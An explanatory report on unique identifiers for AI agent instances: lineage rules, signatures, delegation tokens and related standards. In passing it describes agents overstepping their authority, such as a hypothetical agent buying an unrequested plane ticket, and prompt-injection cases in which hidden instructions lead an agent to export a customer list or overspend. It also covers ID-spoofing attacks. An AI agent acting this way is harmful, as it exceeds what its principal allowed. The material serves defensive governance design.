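# Unique identifiers for AI agent instances as a governance tool

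## What is an agent ID, and what is missing without one?

An agent ID is a unique label for one running AI agent, together with information linked to it, such as who built the agent, who runs it and whom it acts for. An AI agent is an AI system that acts with little step-by-step direction, for example by sending messages, running code or paying for things. Researchers proposed agent IDs in 2023 and 2024 mainly so that someone harmed by an agent could find a responsible human or company, and so that websites, banks and telephone networks could block one misbehaving agent without blocking all agents.

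### Who is involved when an agent buys a plane ticket

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user, who does not live there, notices too late to get a refund.

Several parties could have prevented this. The developer, which trained the model or built the agent, could have made it more reliable. The deployer, which runs the agent for users and is often the same company, could have blocked purchases that nobody had explicitly approved. The user, who started the agent and gave it its task, could have withheld the power to pay. The airline could have insisted on a human's consent. It is the counterparty here, meaning any person, service or other agent that an agent deals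 with. As Shavit and colleagues point out, each party can plausibly blame the others.

Another role is the principal, the legal person (human or company) on whose behalf the agent acts. In the cheesecake story, the user is also the principal. If an office worker had asked the agent to book a business trip, the worker would be the user and the employer would probably be the principal.

The airline receives a booking request, perhaps along with thousands of others from agents that run on the same model. Only one *instance*, or running agent, made the mistake. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a context window (the text a model is working from) and the user who started it, so a chat session is roughly one instance. The distinction matters because instances of the same model can behave very differently. One may have reckless instructions from its user,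 while another has read a web page on which an attacker planted hidden commands. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the running programs on a computer. The operating system gives each program its own process number, even when two are copies of the same software. The comparison fits less well once agents can copy themselves or start other agents, but it is adequate for a ticket purchase.

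### An identifier plus attributes

In the 2024 proposal an ID is a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. The simplest version that Chan and colleagues consider has two parts, a system name that all instances of a system share and a code that belongs to one instance alone. Such a string means little by itself, like the serial number on a toaster. It becomes useful when people can attach attributes to it, and the proposal sorts these into four kinds:

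- **Behaviour**, such as earlier incidents.
- **Properties**, such as test results or the contents of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a system's abilities and risks.
- **Context**, such as the agent's external memory or its system prompt (the standing instructions that it works under).
- **Relations to other instances or systems**: which agent started this one, and which agents it has started in turn.

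An ID can contain an attribute or link to it, and the attribute can be narrow or broad. For example, an incident record might cover only one instance, every instance the same user has started, or every instance of one version of the system. Similarly, an inspector can use an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single plane, to look up that plane's maintenance history and facts about all planes of its type.

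Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that deployers who want to try IDs start with a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that started the instance or that it started. They leave out a per-instance incident history for now because it would be useful only if instances lasted longer. A ten-minute chat session, for example, has little history to look up. They also leave out the user's name, which they think may belong in an ID only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system operates critical infrastructure.

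In the cheesecake example, an ID would have let the airline see that the buyer was an agent, check whether that system had a record of mistaken purchases, and ask for confirmation. Afterwards, the airline would have known which deployer to call, and the deployer would have known which instance to look at. The ID probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake directly, because it wouldn't have shown that the user wanted flour and cream cheese.

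### What existing mechanisms identify

Online services already have many ways to tell visitors apart. In their two papers, Chan and colleagues review the main ones and find that each identifies something other than an agent instance.

| Mechanism | What it picks out | Why it does not pick out one instance across services |
|---|---|---|
| API token (a secret string that software presents to a service to gain access) | The user or device that holds the token | Each service has its own tokens, so nothing links an agent's activity at the airline to its activity at a hotel site, or a sub-agent to the agent that started it |
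| User account | A customer of one service | All of that customer's agents appear as the same customer |
| IP address | A point of connection to the internet | Addresses change, and several people can share one |
| System card | A type of system | Every instance of the system has the same card |
| Watermark (a hidden mark in generated text, images or sound) | Content that an AI system made | The mark carries no information about the particular system |

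Suppose an AI travel-booking agent malfunctions and floods an airline site, a hotel site and a car-hire site with malformed requests. The airline can protect itself by revoking the agent's API token and blocking its IP address, but the agent can continue on the other two sites because these measures apply only to the airline's own. If all three companies complain to the deployer, their complaints will contain no shared identifier for the agent, and the deployer may not realise that they concern the same instance.

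*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, describes another weakness of accounts. Some agents work inside the user's own browser or app session, so the service sees an ordinary logged-in customer and may be unable to tell that software is doing the clicking.

More detail about the model doesn't identify the instance either. A model hash is a short string computed from a model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls it a "partial identifier" because it groups agents of the same release but can't distinguish between instances. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to websites, described the security risk in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency. It said that two agents on the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if their contexts differ, and that current systems have no standard way to represent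 the difference. An attacker can therefore take an identity trusted in one context and reuse it in another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for IDs that distinguish otherwise identical agents.

Many deployed agents offered counterparties much less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published stable IP ranges and user-agent strings, the short texts that browsers and other programs send to identify themselves to websites. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and residential or local IP addresses, so their traffic resembled a human's. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation suggests.

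Agent IDs add most when an agent works across many services, deals with other agents, or hands parts of its task to sub-agents. They add less when an agent deals with a single bank through an account whose holder the bank has verified, because the bank can already trace the account to a responsible person.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

People often use "agent identity" to mean any of three things, which the 2025 infrastructure paper separates. An *agent ID* refers to an instance and carries or links to information about it. *Identity binding* connects the agent to a legal person. *Certification* provides assurance that a claim about the agent is true.

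In identity binding, someone verifies who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or to its actions. Chan and colleagues stress that the link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, say for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is behind the agent. A car's licence plate works in roughly this way, since other drivers can note down the plate but need the registry to connect it to a name. AI Frontiers, a newsletter, used the same comparison when it published a workshop's design for agent IDs in August 2026.

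Certification covers claims such as which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has permission to exercise, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. Someone has to make each claim, others have to be able to check it, and there has to be a way to withdraw it when it stops being true. How far a certificate can be trusted depends largely on the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified the privacy policies of websites, often without any checks. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

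An agent can have any of these without the others. If it has an ID but no binding, the airline can recognise the instance that caused trouble yesterday but does not know whose it is. If the agent is bound to a travel company but has no ID, the airline knows the company is responsible but not which of its five hundred agents made the booking. A certificate of careful data handling may be accurate even if the agent's principal is anonymous.

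### Signatures and certificates

An identifier that is only text proves very little, because any program can put a false name in a request. The usual remedy is a digital signature.

Signing depends on a pair of keys, which are large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message *m*, the owner's software combines *m* with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone can then use the public key to check *s* against *m*, without seeing the private key. The check succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and nobody has altered *m* since, even by one character. (Forgery is possible in theory but would take an impractical amount of computing.)

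An impostor can generate a pair of keys too, so others need a way to check whose key it is. They can use a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a body they trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. Websites get theirs from organisations called certificate authorities. When someone opens the airline's site, the browser checks the authority's signature on the certificate and then checks that the site holds the matching private key. The same technique works for other statements. A *credential* is any signed digital statement about an agent or its principal that others can check, for example that a certain company has authorised the agent to spend up to 500 euros.

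The software developer Simon Willison recorded the headers that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sent to a website. The user-agent string was the one Chrome sends from a Mac, although another header gave the operating system as Linux. Judged by the string alone, the visitor would have looked like a person using a browser. But the request also carried a digital signature, and the site could confirm who sent it by checking the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, sets out a common way for automated senders to sign requests and for websites to find their public keys.

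A valid signature of this kind shows that the request came from ChatGPT agent, but not which of the many running instances sent it, because the key identifies the product as a whole. To identify the instance, the deployer would have to add an instance identifier to the message before signing it. A signature also doesn't guarantee that the signed content is true, since a deployer can sign an outdated system card by mistake. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards and research, describes another limit, which is specific to AI. A credential that correctly states what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input.

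### How the proposal developed

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems," a white paper by Shavit and colleagues, contains an early version of the idea. They wanted a fallback for cases where nobody can prevent a harm, as when a criminal uses an agent to run a scam. They reasoned that the criminal might be deterred if tracing were likely. So they suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user behind it. Identification would stay optional in many circumstances, to limit surveillance, but counterparties in high-stakes dealings could demand it before starting. One limitation they acknowledged is that some victims never deal with the agent and so can't ask for its ID, as when a hacker uses an agent to develop an attack.

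In January 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discussed identifiers alongside real-time monitoring of agents and logs of their activity. It presented identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks, from marking content to accompanying everything an agent does, including a request to an airline's booking system. In this version, an identifier might reveal only that *some* agent was involved, or it might identify a particular one. The paper also introduced an "agent card" for the attached information, much of which reappears among the attributes in the later proposal. The 2024 paper explicitly did not call for immediate adoption.

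*IDs for AI Systems* followed the same year, with several of the same authors, and focused on identifying individual instances. It recommended only "limited experimentation", mainly where agents can greatly affect the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people. Chan and colleagues thought a universal requirement might not be warranted, given the burden on those who would implement it, the privacy risks and the uncertainty about wider social effects. They suggested that a payment service might slow down agents that present no ID but should still let them in.

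*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Estonia has announced personal ID numbers for agents (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Engineers are still working on the basics of identifying agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the problem as a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

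*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) departs most clearly from the caution of 2024, arguing that agents should have to identify themselves and their principals to the platforms they use. It reasons that a user's agent should normally be allowed to do whatever the user may do on a platform, but that the platform cannot apply this rule unless it can verify the agent and the person behind it. An agent without an ID would therefore be breaking the rules, whereas under the 2024 recommendation it would get slower service.

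## What counts as one agent when agents can be copied and split?

A rule that every agent must carry an ID works only if people can tell where one agent ends and the next begins. This is easy with aircraft, because each plane has a single airframe that can't be quickly copied. An AI agent has no equivalent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person in 2030 who accepts an app's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The app's agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and the group consults agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits, because the person's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one named in the records. It is unclear whether the original and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the other companies'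 agents count separately.

Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why agents are hard to count. Agents work in swarms. Agents on different models can cooperate so closely that they may act as one. Operators can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece until nothing original is left. Some agents last for seconds and others for years. A copy of an agent may include only the model, the model and its instructions, or both of these and the whole conversation so far. Observers have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which can mislead them. The first five are closer to record-keeping problems, while the sixth matters mainly to people who want to hold the AI itself liable. They need "thick" identity, a way to pick out an AI with stable goals of its own.

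### Rules for assigning identifiers

Chan and colleagues proposed bookkeeping rules in 2024. They write the two-part identifier as `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. A deployer could add details such as when the instance started.

Most of the rules follow from the idea that an ID should lead to whatever has causally influenced the agent's behaviour. If an attacker planted hidden instructions in a session an hour ago, that matters to the next airline the session contacts, but hidden instructions in a stranger's session normally don't matter to that airline unless the two sessions interact or share something such as a bank account.

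A new chat gets a new instance identifier because its context window is empty, so the user's earlier sessions don't influence it, and because the deployer can easily detect when the user presses a button in its own software to start one. This reasoning is weaker if the product carries memories from one chat to the next. Chan and colleagues' simple definition of an instance leaves out memory.

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old identifier when a user reloads a saved session, since the session's past incidents and context still bear on what it does. A deployer can instead issue a new identifier and link it to the old one, which preserves the same information.

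Regenerating an output means asking for another answer to the same prompt. If the product lets the user continue from both answers, the two branches share a past but don't necessarily affect each other. Each branch gets its own identifier, with a link to their common ancestor.

A composite system is a new instance that someone builds from existing ones. For example, a program might take two users' instances, make them debate and return the result to both users. The original instances can keep running alongside the composite, so it cannot reuse either of their identifiers. It gets a new one, with links to its parts.

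Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can change the behaviour of every instance, so the system gets a new system identifier that links back to the original one. Swapping the underlying model also changes the system identifier. For example, ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 count as different systems.

Some products already do much of this for their users' convenience. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, resuming a session continues the saved conversation, while branching copies the conversation under a new session ID and leaves the original intact. If a user resumes one session in two terminal windows, the documentation says, the messages from both are interleaved in a single transcript, so one identifier covers two lines of activity. If a user copies a transcript file by hand into a second project, a search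 for its ID from elsewhere can fail, because the software does not choose arbitrarily between the copies.

A reloaded session may also behave differently from before. In Claude Code, for example, the user can resume a session with different tools or permissions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports a subtler change. Some agents in its experiments seemed to resume a conversation appropriately but identified themselves as the underlying model, not as the persona their deployer had given them. The experiments compressed the time between turns, so they provide little evidence about long pauses. The reload rule still holds because incidents from before the reload remain relevant, but these results are a good reason not to identify an agent by asking it who it is.

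### Copies and permissions

Keeping an old identifier is riskier when the identifier also grants permissions. Suppose a payment agent with a total limit of 100 units has spent 80, and its operator then restores yesterday's version. If the restored version takes back its old identity and records, it may appear to have the full 100 again, even though the 80 units are still spent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore gives a restored version a new identity and a new authorisation, even when its code is identical to the old version's.

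This doesn't contradict the reload rule, because reloading a chat continues it from where it stopped, whereas a rollback returns the agent to an earlier state. A deployer could address both concerns by linking the restored agent to its history without letting it inherit the old permissions.

Copying raises a similar problem. If an agent with a spending limit of 100 splits into two and each copy inherits the limit, the pair can spend 200. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which a copy's permissions can be no wider than the original's, but that rule alone would still let the pair spend 200. Zhu and Wang instead stop the original and divide its unspent budget among the copies. Both implementations of their prototype made the intended decision in all 32 test cases. Dividing the budget guarantees that total spending stays within the original limit only if every payment passes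 through a checkpoint that consults a shared ledger, and the guarantee does not cover mergers, where one agent has several parents.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a conference in Lisbon. The agent runs on north-2, a system at a deployer called North. It is an orchestrator, which divides up the task and starts other agents, or *sub-agents*, to do the parts. Two of these also run at North, one looking for flights and one for hotels. The third translates the invitations and runs on south-7, a system at a second deployer, South, which the orchestrator reaches with the user's API key.

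On Monday evening the user regenerates the hotel agent's shortlist but keeps the old one open to compare. On Tuesday morning the user reloads the orchestrator's session. The 2024 rules produce these identifiers:

```
north-2:a01     orchestrator (same identifier after the reload)
 |
 |---- north-2:a02     flights
 |
 |---- north-2:a03     hotels, first shortlist
 |       |
 |       |---- north-2:a04     hotels, regenerated shortlist
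 |
 |- - - south-7:k77    translation
                       (neither deployer alone can see this link)
```

There are five identifiers. The reload adds none, and the regenerated shortlist adds a04. (In Chan and colleagues' own diagram of a branch, the original carries on and the copy is the new instance, so a03 keeps its identifier here.)

The lines in the drawing are the *lineage*, the recorded links from each agent to those that started it and those it started. If a04 mistakenly books forty rooms, the hotel can report that identifier to North. North can then follow the links up to a01 and check the orchestrator's instructions. It can also check a03, because if the mistake came from a misleading web page read before the branches separated, a03 has read that page too.

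North can draw all the solid lines itself, because those events happened in its own software. Tools for this exist. Anthropic's monitoring tools for Claude Code nest a sub-agent's activity under its parent's, so the whole chain appears as one trace. *Session IDs*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo software, describes one field for a session's ID and another for the parent session's ID.

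The link drawn as a dashed line is harder to establish. North's logs can show that a01 sent a request to South, but not which instance South started in response. South's logs can show that k77 began when a request arrived with the user's API key, but not that a01 sent it. If a01 includes its identifier in the request, South can record a01 as k77's ancestor. Otherwise an investigator has to obtain both companies' logs and match them up.

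OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. At present, a single OAuth identifier may stand for an entire platform with many agents running at once. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for passing on an identifier for each agent instance, with rules for recording the chain when an agent starts sub-agents. The proposal is one engineer's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

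Some links would be missing even if both deployers cooperated. The user could paste the orchestrator's conversation into a new chat, which the deployer's software would record only as a new chat. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer could search a user's sessions for similar text, but they consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high. The user could also run a program on a laptop that combines the answers of a02 and k77 and acts on the result. No deployer could notice this composite system or give it an identifier. Lineage is therefore most reliable for people who have no reason to hide it, and it is harder to maintain when millions of agents each exist for only seconds.

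### Other units an ID could name

The conference example contains five instances but only two systems, two customer accounts and one task. An ID could name any of these, and each choice suits a different purpose.

| Unit | What it is good for | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Model or system | Warning people about a flaw that all instances of a version share | One reckless session has the same name as a million harmless ones |
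| Deployment (one configured agent that an organisation keeps available) | Setting standing permissions and naming an accountable employee | Many conversations can run under one deployment |
| User account | Billing, and reaching whoever gave the instructions | All of a user's agents look the same |
| Task | Checking whether an action fits what the principal asked for | Several agents can share a task, and one agent can do several |
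| Cryptographic key | Proving that a message came from someone who controls the key | The key's owner decides how many agents share it |
| Instance | Finding and isolating the session that went wrong | A short session has little history |

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which companies use to manage their agents' access, can give each deployment of an agent its own identity. In Microsoft's example, a company has separate sales assistants for North America, South America and several kinds of customer. Each can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. They all come from one template, so an administrator can disable them together. Identifying each deployment makes sense for a company deciding which of its agents may read customer records. It is much less useful to an outside airline, because each identity works only within the company's own Entra directory and covers all of that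 assistant's conversations.

A long-lived personal assistant needs to count as the same agent after its model changes. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as its identity record, its memory and its code, and treat the model, the computer and the chat app as replaceable. They moved one agent between computers, between chat apps and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its memory and its record of past tasks. By their definition it is still the same agent, but under the 2024 rules the change of model alone would require a new system identifier.

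Both answers are reasonable, because counterparties want to know different things. A bank worried about a weakness in one model needs to know that the model has changed, while a supplier with an unpaid invoice needs to know that it is still dealing with the same customer.

However, Zhao and Zhao point out that even with a durable name, copying the agent's files to two servers creates two agents with the same identifier. They propose letting only one copy at a time hold the authority to act, but this does not stop a malicious copy with its own working credentials from acting.

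The draft protocol in *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) assigns separate identifiers to the agent, its owner, the session, the task, each request and each action, instead of choosing one unit to identify. It links these identifiers so that later tampering can be detected. An investigator could then start from whichever unit mattered, but someone would have to keep many more records.

### From 20 milliseconds to 20 years

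In their report on the August 2026 workshop, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) write that an ID protocol must handle agents that fork into separate versions, exist as identical clones or merge with other agents. They add that it should track agents' genealogy and authorisations over time, and work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for those that exist for 20 years.

An agent that exists for only 20 milliseconds cannot wait for a distant registry to issue its identifier, because a message takes longer than that to cross the Atlantic and come back. Its deployer would have to create an identifier on the spot and perhaps register it later. An agent that lasts 20 years needs an identifier that outlasts whoever issued it, because the model, the keys and possibly the deployer will change in that time.

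Mergers are the least settled case. Chan and colleagues would give the merged agent a new identifier with links to both parents, which preserves its history. But if the parents acted for different principals, the links alone don't determine who is responsible for the new agent or which of the old permissions it keeps. Hadfield and colleagues state the requirement but don't explain how their design would meet it.

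### Does an ID need a theory of the self?

*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, argues that no single unit is the correct one for counting AIs. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. A logger has reason to count each tree separately, since felling one leaves the others standing, but it makes sense to call the whole grove one organism too. The essay finds the same ambiguity in AI, where the individual might be a conversation, a model, a family of successive models, the character that a model plays, or a loose collective of similar systems. It advises researchers to ask whether their conclusions would still hold if they chose a different unit.

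Some of the case for agent IDs passes this test. Finding the user who gave an instruction doesn't depend on whether the "real" agent is the session or the model. Stopping bad behaviour depends more on that choice, because if all instances of a model tend to make the same mistake, the others can still repeat it after one is blocked. Chan and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that the behaviour of other instances can help to predict what a given instance will do. Such information can be attached to the system half of the identifier.

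Philosophers have a more basic worry that there may be nothing lasting for the identifier to name. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites John Locke's view that we can hold people to their promises because they persist over time, and argues that a consistent AI persona is not that kind of persistence. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes current systems as having "instrumental fluency without subject persistence", meaning that they can reread notes from an earlier conversation but have no lasting identity that constrains what they do next. Neither work is an argument against agent IDs, but if they are right, "the same agent as yesterday" may not describe any deep fact.

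An ID system can work without a settled definition of one agent. Courts number their cases and have rules for splitting and combining them, without a theory of what a case is. Similarly, Chan and colleagues call an instance an abstraction. They add that if an ID links an instance to the ones it came from, rival definitions of an instance become equivalent for the ID's purposes. Suppose someone copies a conversation and continues the copy separately. One person may say that the copy began at the moment of copying, and another that it includes the whole earlier conversation. If the copy's ID links to the original, both can find the same history.

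This reply is convincing when the aim is to find a responsible human or company, because both persist. It is weaker when links are missing, such as when a user pastes a conversation by hand. In those cases, the definition of one agent determines which record follows the agent.

The convention also affects who owes what. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulation in which copied agents did the same work under three sets of rules. The technical record was identical in all 64 attempts. But under ordinary market rules, each copy was a new supplier that owed the work and received the payment, while under another set, the whole lineage shared a single duty. Every task succeeded, so the simulation did not test who would bear the loss if a task failed.

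A convention can also create loopholes. If incident records are attached only to instances, a user whose agent has a bad record can escape it by starting a new chat. Attaching serious incidents to the user as well would close that loophole, but each of that user's later agents would then start with a record of incidents it did not cause.

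## How can anyone check that an ID is real?

An airline can look up an agent's incident record only if the agent presents its own ID. Someone whose agent has a bad record has a reason to present a different ID.

Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an ID. The ID that arrives must be the one its author created. The author it names must be its real author. It must belong to the instance that presents it. Finally, the counterparty must trust the author. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a trustworthy author can still make a mistake. An attacker can break the other conditions in these ways:

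| Attack | What the attacker does | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes a real ID on its way to the airline, for example by deleting an incident | An encrypted connection (TLS, the protection behind "https" addresses) |
| ID spoofing | Writes a new ID and claims that a well-known deployer issued it | The deployer's digital signature, with a trusted third party confirming whose key it is |
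| Instance spoofing | Copies a genuine ID and presents it with a different agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and what the agent sends |

Instance spoofing is probably the hardest of these to prevent, because the copied ID is genuine and the deployer's signature on it is valid. An airline's server can't check the ID against the agent using it the way a border guard checks a passport against its holder's face. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest linking the ID to the agent's output, much as the C2PA standard attaches signed statements about origin to images and other content. If one signature covers both the ID and the message, someone who copies the ID can't move it to another message.

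*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) points out that any change to a signed message, even a harmless one, invalidates the signature. If a travel site reformats the dates in a booking before passing it on, the signature check fails and the airline can't tell whether the cause was reformatting or fraud.

None of this helps if the ID's author is dishonest. A scammer can register a company, get a certificate in the company's name and sign IDs for its own agents. Chan and colleagues leave the question of whom to trust outside their paper. They warn that if IDs become common before they are verifiable, an attacker's agent could send spam or break into computers under somebody else's ID, and the innocent user might lack the expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

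### One booking, step by step

Suppose north-2:a02, the flight agent from the Lisbon conference, is about to buy a ticket. The steps below combine the 2024 proposal with Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major's draft standard for signing automated requests. They show how a complete system could work, and go further than most companies do now.

1. North, the deployer, has a company key pair and publishes the public key on its website. When a02 starts, North's software generates a second key pair for a02 alone, which takes well under a millisecond.
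2. North issues a credential, signed with the company key. It states that the identifier north-2:a02 goes with a02's public key until six o'clock this evening. It can also include attributes, such as a link to the system card.
3. The agent produces a booking request. Ordinary software around the model signs the request with a02's private key and adds the time of signing and an expiry time.
4. The airline fetches North's public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks North's signature on the credential. It then takes a02's public key from the credential and checks the signature on the request.
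5. The airline checks whether North has revoked the credential since issuing it.
6. The airline checks whether the user's permission covers this purchase, and then applies limits of its own. Loosemore suggests spending caps and a fresh "are you sure?" to the user before anything unusual or irreversible.
7. The airline makes the booking, keeps a record and sends the user a receipt.

How much protection this gives depends on what the signature covers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, notes that the draft requires it to cover only the domain that the request is addressed to. The rest is optional because most automated traffic just fetches pages, and the signature covers the body of a request only if the sender adds a digest of it. Signing only the domain is adequate for reading a timetable but not for making a booking, because a compromised server between the agent and the airline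 could change one seat to forty without invalidating the signature.

An attacker who obtains a signed request can also resend it unchanged until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare, which checks signatures for many websites, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a request before.

Web Bot Auth has no step 5. If someone steals a private key, the owner can only remove the matching public key from its website. Each site that checks signatures stops accepting the stolen key when it next refreshes its saved copy, so a site that refreshes once a day could accept the thief's requests for almost a day. Deployers can reduce the problem by using credentials that expire quickly, since a thief can use a ten-minute credential for ten minutes at most. The airline could also check with North on every request, which would catch a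 revocation sooner but would slow each booking and show North which sites the agent visits.

The record in step 7 is better evidence than an ordinary log because the airline couldn't have produced the signature without a02's private key. But the airline needs to keep the credential and North's public key along with the request. Deployers replace their keys from time to time, so an airline that kept only the request might be unable to recheck it a year later. Web Bot Auth makes replacing keys easy because it identifies a sender by the web address where its keys are published, which stays the same when the keys change.

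### How a user authorises an agent

At step 4 the airline knows that the request came from a02, but not whether anyone allowed a02 to buy a ticket. Many agents avoid the need for separate permission by using the user's own access. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes an agent that follows hidden instructions and exports a customer list with an employee's access token. In the company's logs, the export looks like a legitimate one that the employee ran at two in the morning.

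The design by South and colleagues keeps the user and the agent separate. It extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, in which a company such as Google acts as an OpenID provider and vouches for the user. The agent carries three tokens, which are signed digital statements:

- The user's ID token says who the user is, as in an ordinary login today.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include attributes such as its known limitations.
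- The delegation token says that this user allows this agent to do certain things until a certain time.

The user signs the delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, for example their hashes, which change if the tokens do. An attacker therefore can't attach the user's permission to a different agent. The token can also include an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn the permission.

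The agent-ID token needs an identifier that the airline can interpret. South and colleagues distinguish *local identifiers*, which are unique within one organisation's systems, from *global identifiers*, which work anywhere on the internet. In the conference example, a02 is a local identifier. The longer form north-2:a02 is global only if no other deployer calls a system north-2, and adding North's web domain would ensure that it is unique. The home organisation keeps a table that maps each global identifier to a local one, so North can find the right session when the airline asks about an agent.

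A user can limit a delegation by task ("draft a financial report") or by resource, such as a folder, a website or an account. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them. Relying on a language model to interpret a rule such as "don't reveal sensitive data" is riskier, because the model may misinterpret the rule or an attacker may manipulate the model into ignoring it.

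Most users won't write formal access rules, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft them. A user might write that the agent may use the folders about one project but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects or approves. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss errors in the list, and that people who see many approval requests start approving them without reading them.

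In the cheesecake example, the airline could have refused the purchase if the agent had carried a delegation token valid only for grocery shops. This depends on the airline reading the token, and South and colleagues list reliance on third parties to enforce the limits as one of the approach's weaknesses.

The design has other drawbacks. The user may have to authorise the agent separately at every service. The OpenID provider also takes part in every login, so it can see which services a person's agents use. South and colleagues describe an alternative, the W3C's Verifiable Credentials, which an agent can hold and present directly, revealing only the facts that a service needs. This is better for privacy, but the tools for renewing and revoking such credentials are less mature.

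### A narrower token for a sub-agent

The user of the conference agent deals only with the orchestrator, a01. When a01 starts a02 to book flights, a02 needs some of a01's permissions but not all of them. The two tokens might look like this:

```
Token 1   from the user to north-2:a01
          may book flights and rooms, and order translations
          up to 5,000 euros
          valid until Friday 18:00

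Token 2   from north-2:a01 to north-2:a02
          may book flights to Lisbon
          up to 1,200 euros
          valid until Tuesday 20:00
          refers to token 1
```

Each line of token 2 stays within the matching line of token 1, and the airline can check this if it receives both. If a misleading web page persuades a02 to book forty hotel rooms, the hotel should refuse, but the page could still persuade a02 to buy an overpriced flight to Lisbon for 1,100 euros, because the token allows that purchase.

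OAuth has had a published method for issuing tokens like the second one, called token exchange, since January 2020. The orchestrator sends its token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and asks for a more limited one for a02. The new token has one field for the person who delegated the task and another for the agent that is acting, so the airline's log shows both. The token can also list earlier agents in the chain, such as a01, but under the standard, services must base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. A service can therefore follow the standard fully without checking that permissions narrowed at each step.

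Narrow tokens also don't limit what several sub-agents spend in total. As with copied agents, that takes a shared ledger.

Passing limits to an agent at another company is harder, because its systems may describe permissions differently. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes the user's limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent then approves it, and the exchange goes into a log. This procedure should catch honest misunderstandings, but it wouldn't stop an accounting agent that replied correctly and then read the whole table, unless the software that controls the data enforced the limit.

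### Which parts are internet standards?

Many of the documents about agent identity on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) website are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that anyone can submit. For example, *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann and colleagues, 2026) would tie an access token to a key so that a thief who copied the token couldn't use it without the key. The IETF notes on the draft's page that it is "not endorsed by the IETF" and has "no formal standing". Even if a working group adopts a draft as its own working text, the draft has to pass further review before it becomes a standard.

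| Work | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | A general way to sign web requests | Standard, published February 2024 |
| OAuth token exchange | Tokens that name both the user and the agent | Standard, published January 2020 |
| Web Bot Auth | A common way for bots to sign requests and publish keys | Draft, adopted by a working group in September 2026 |
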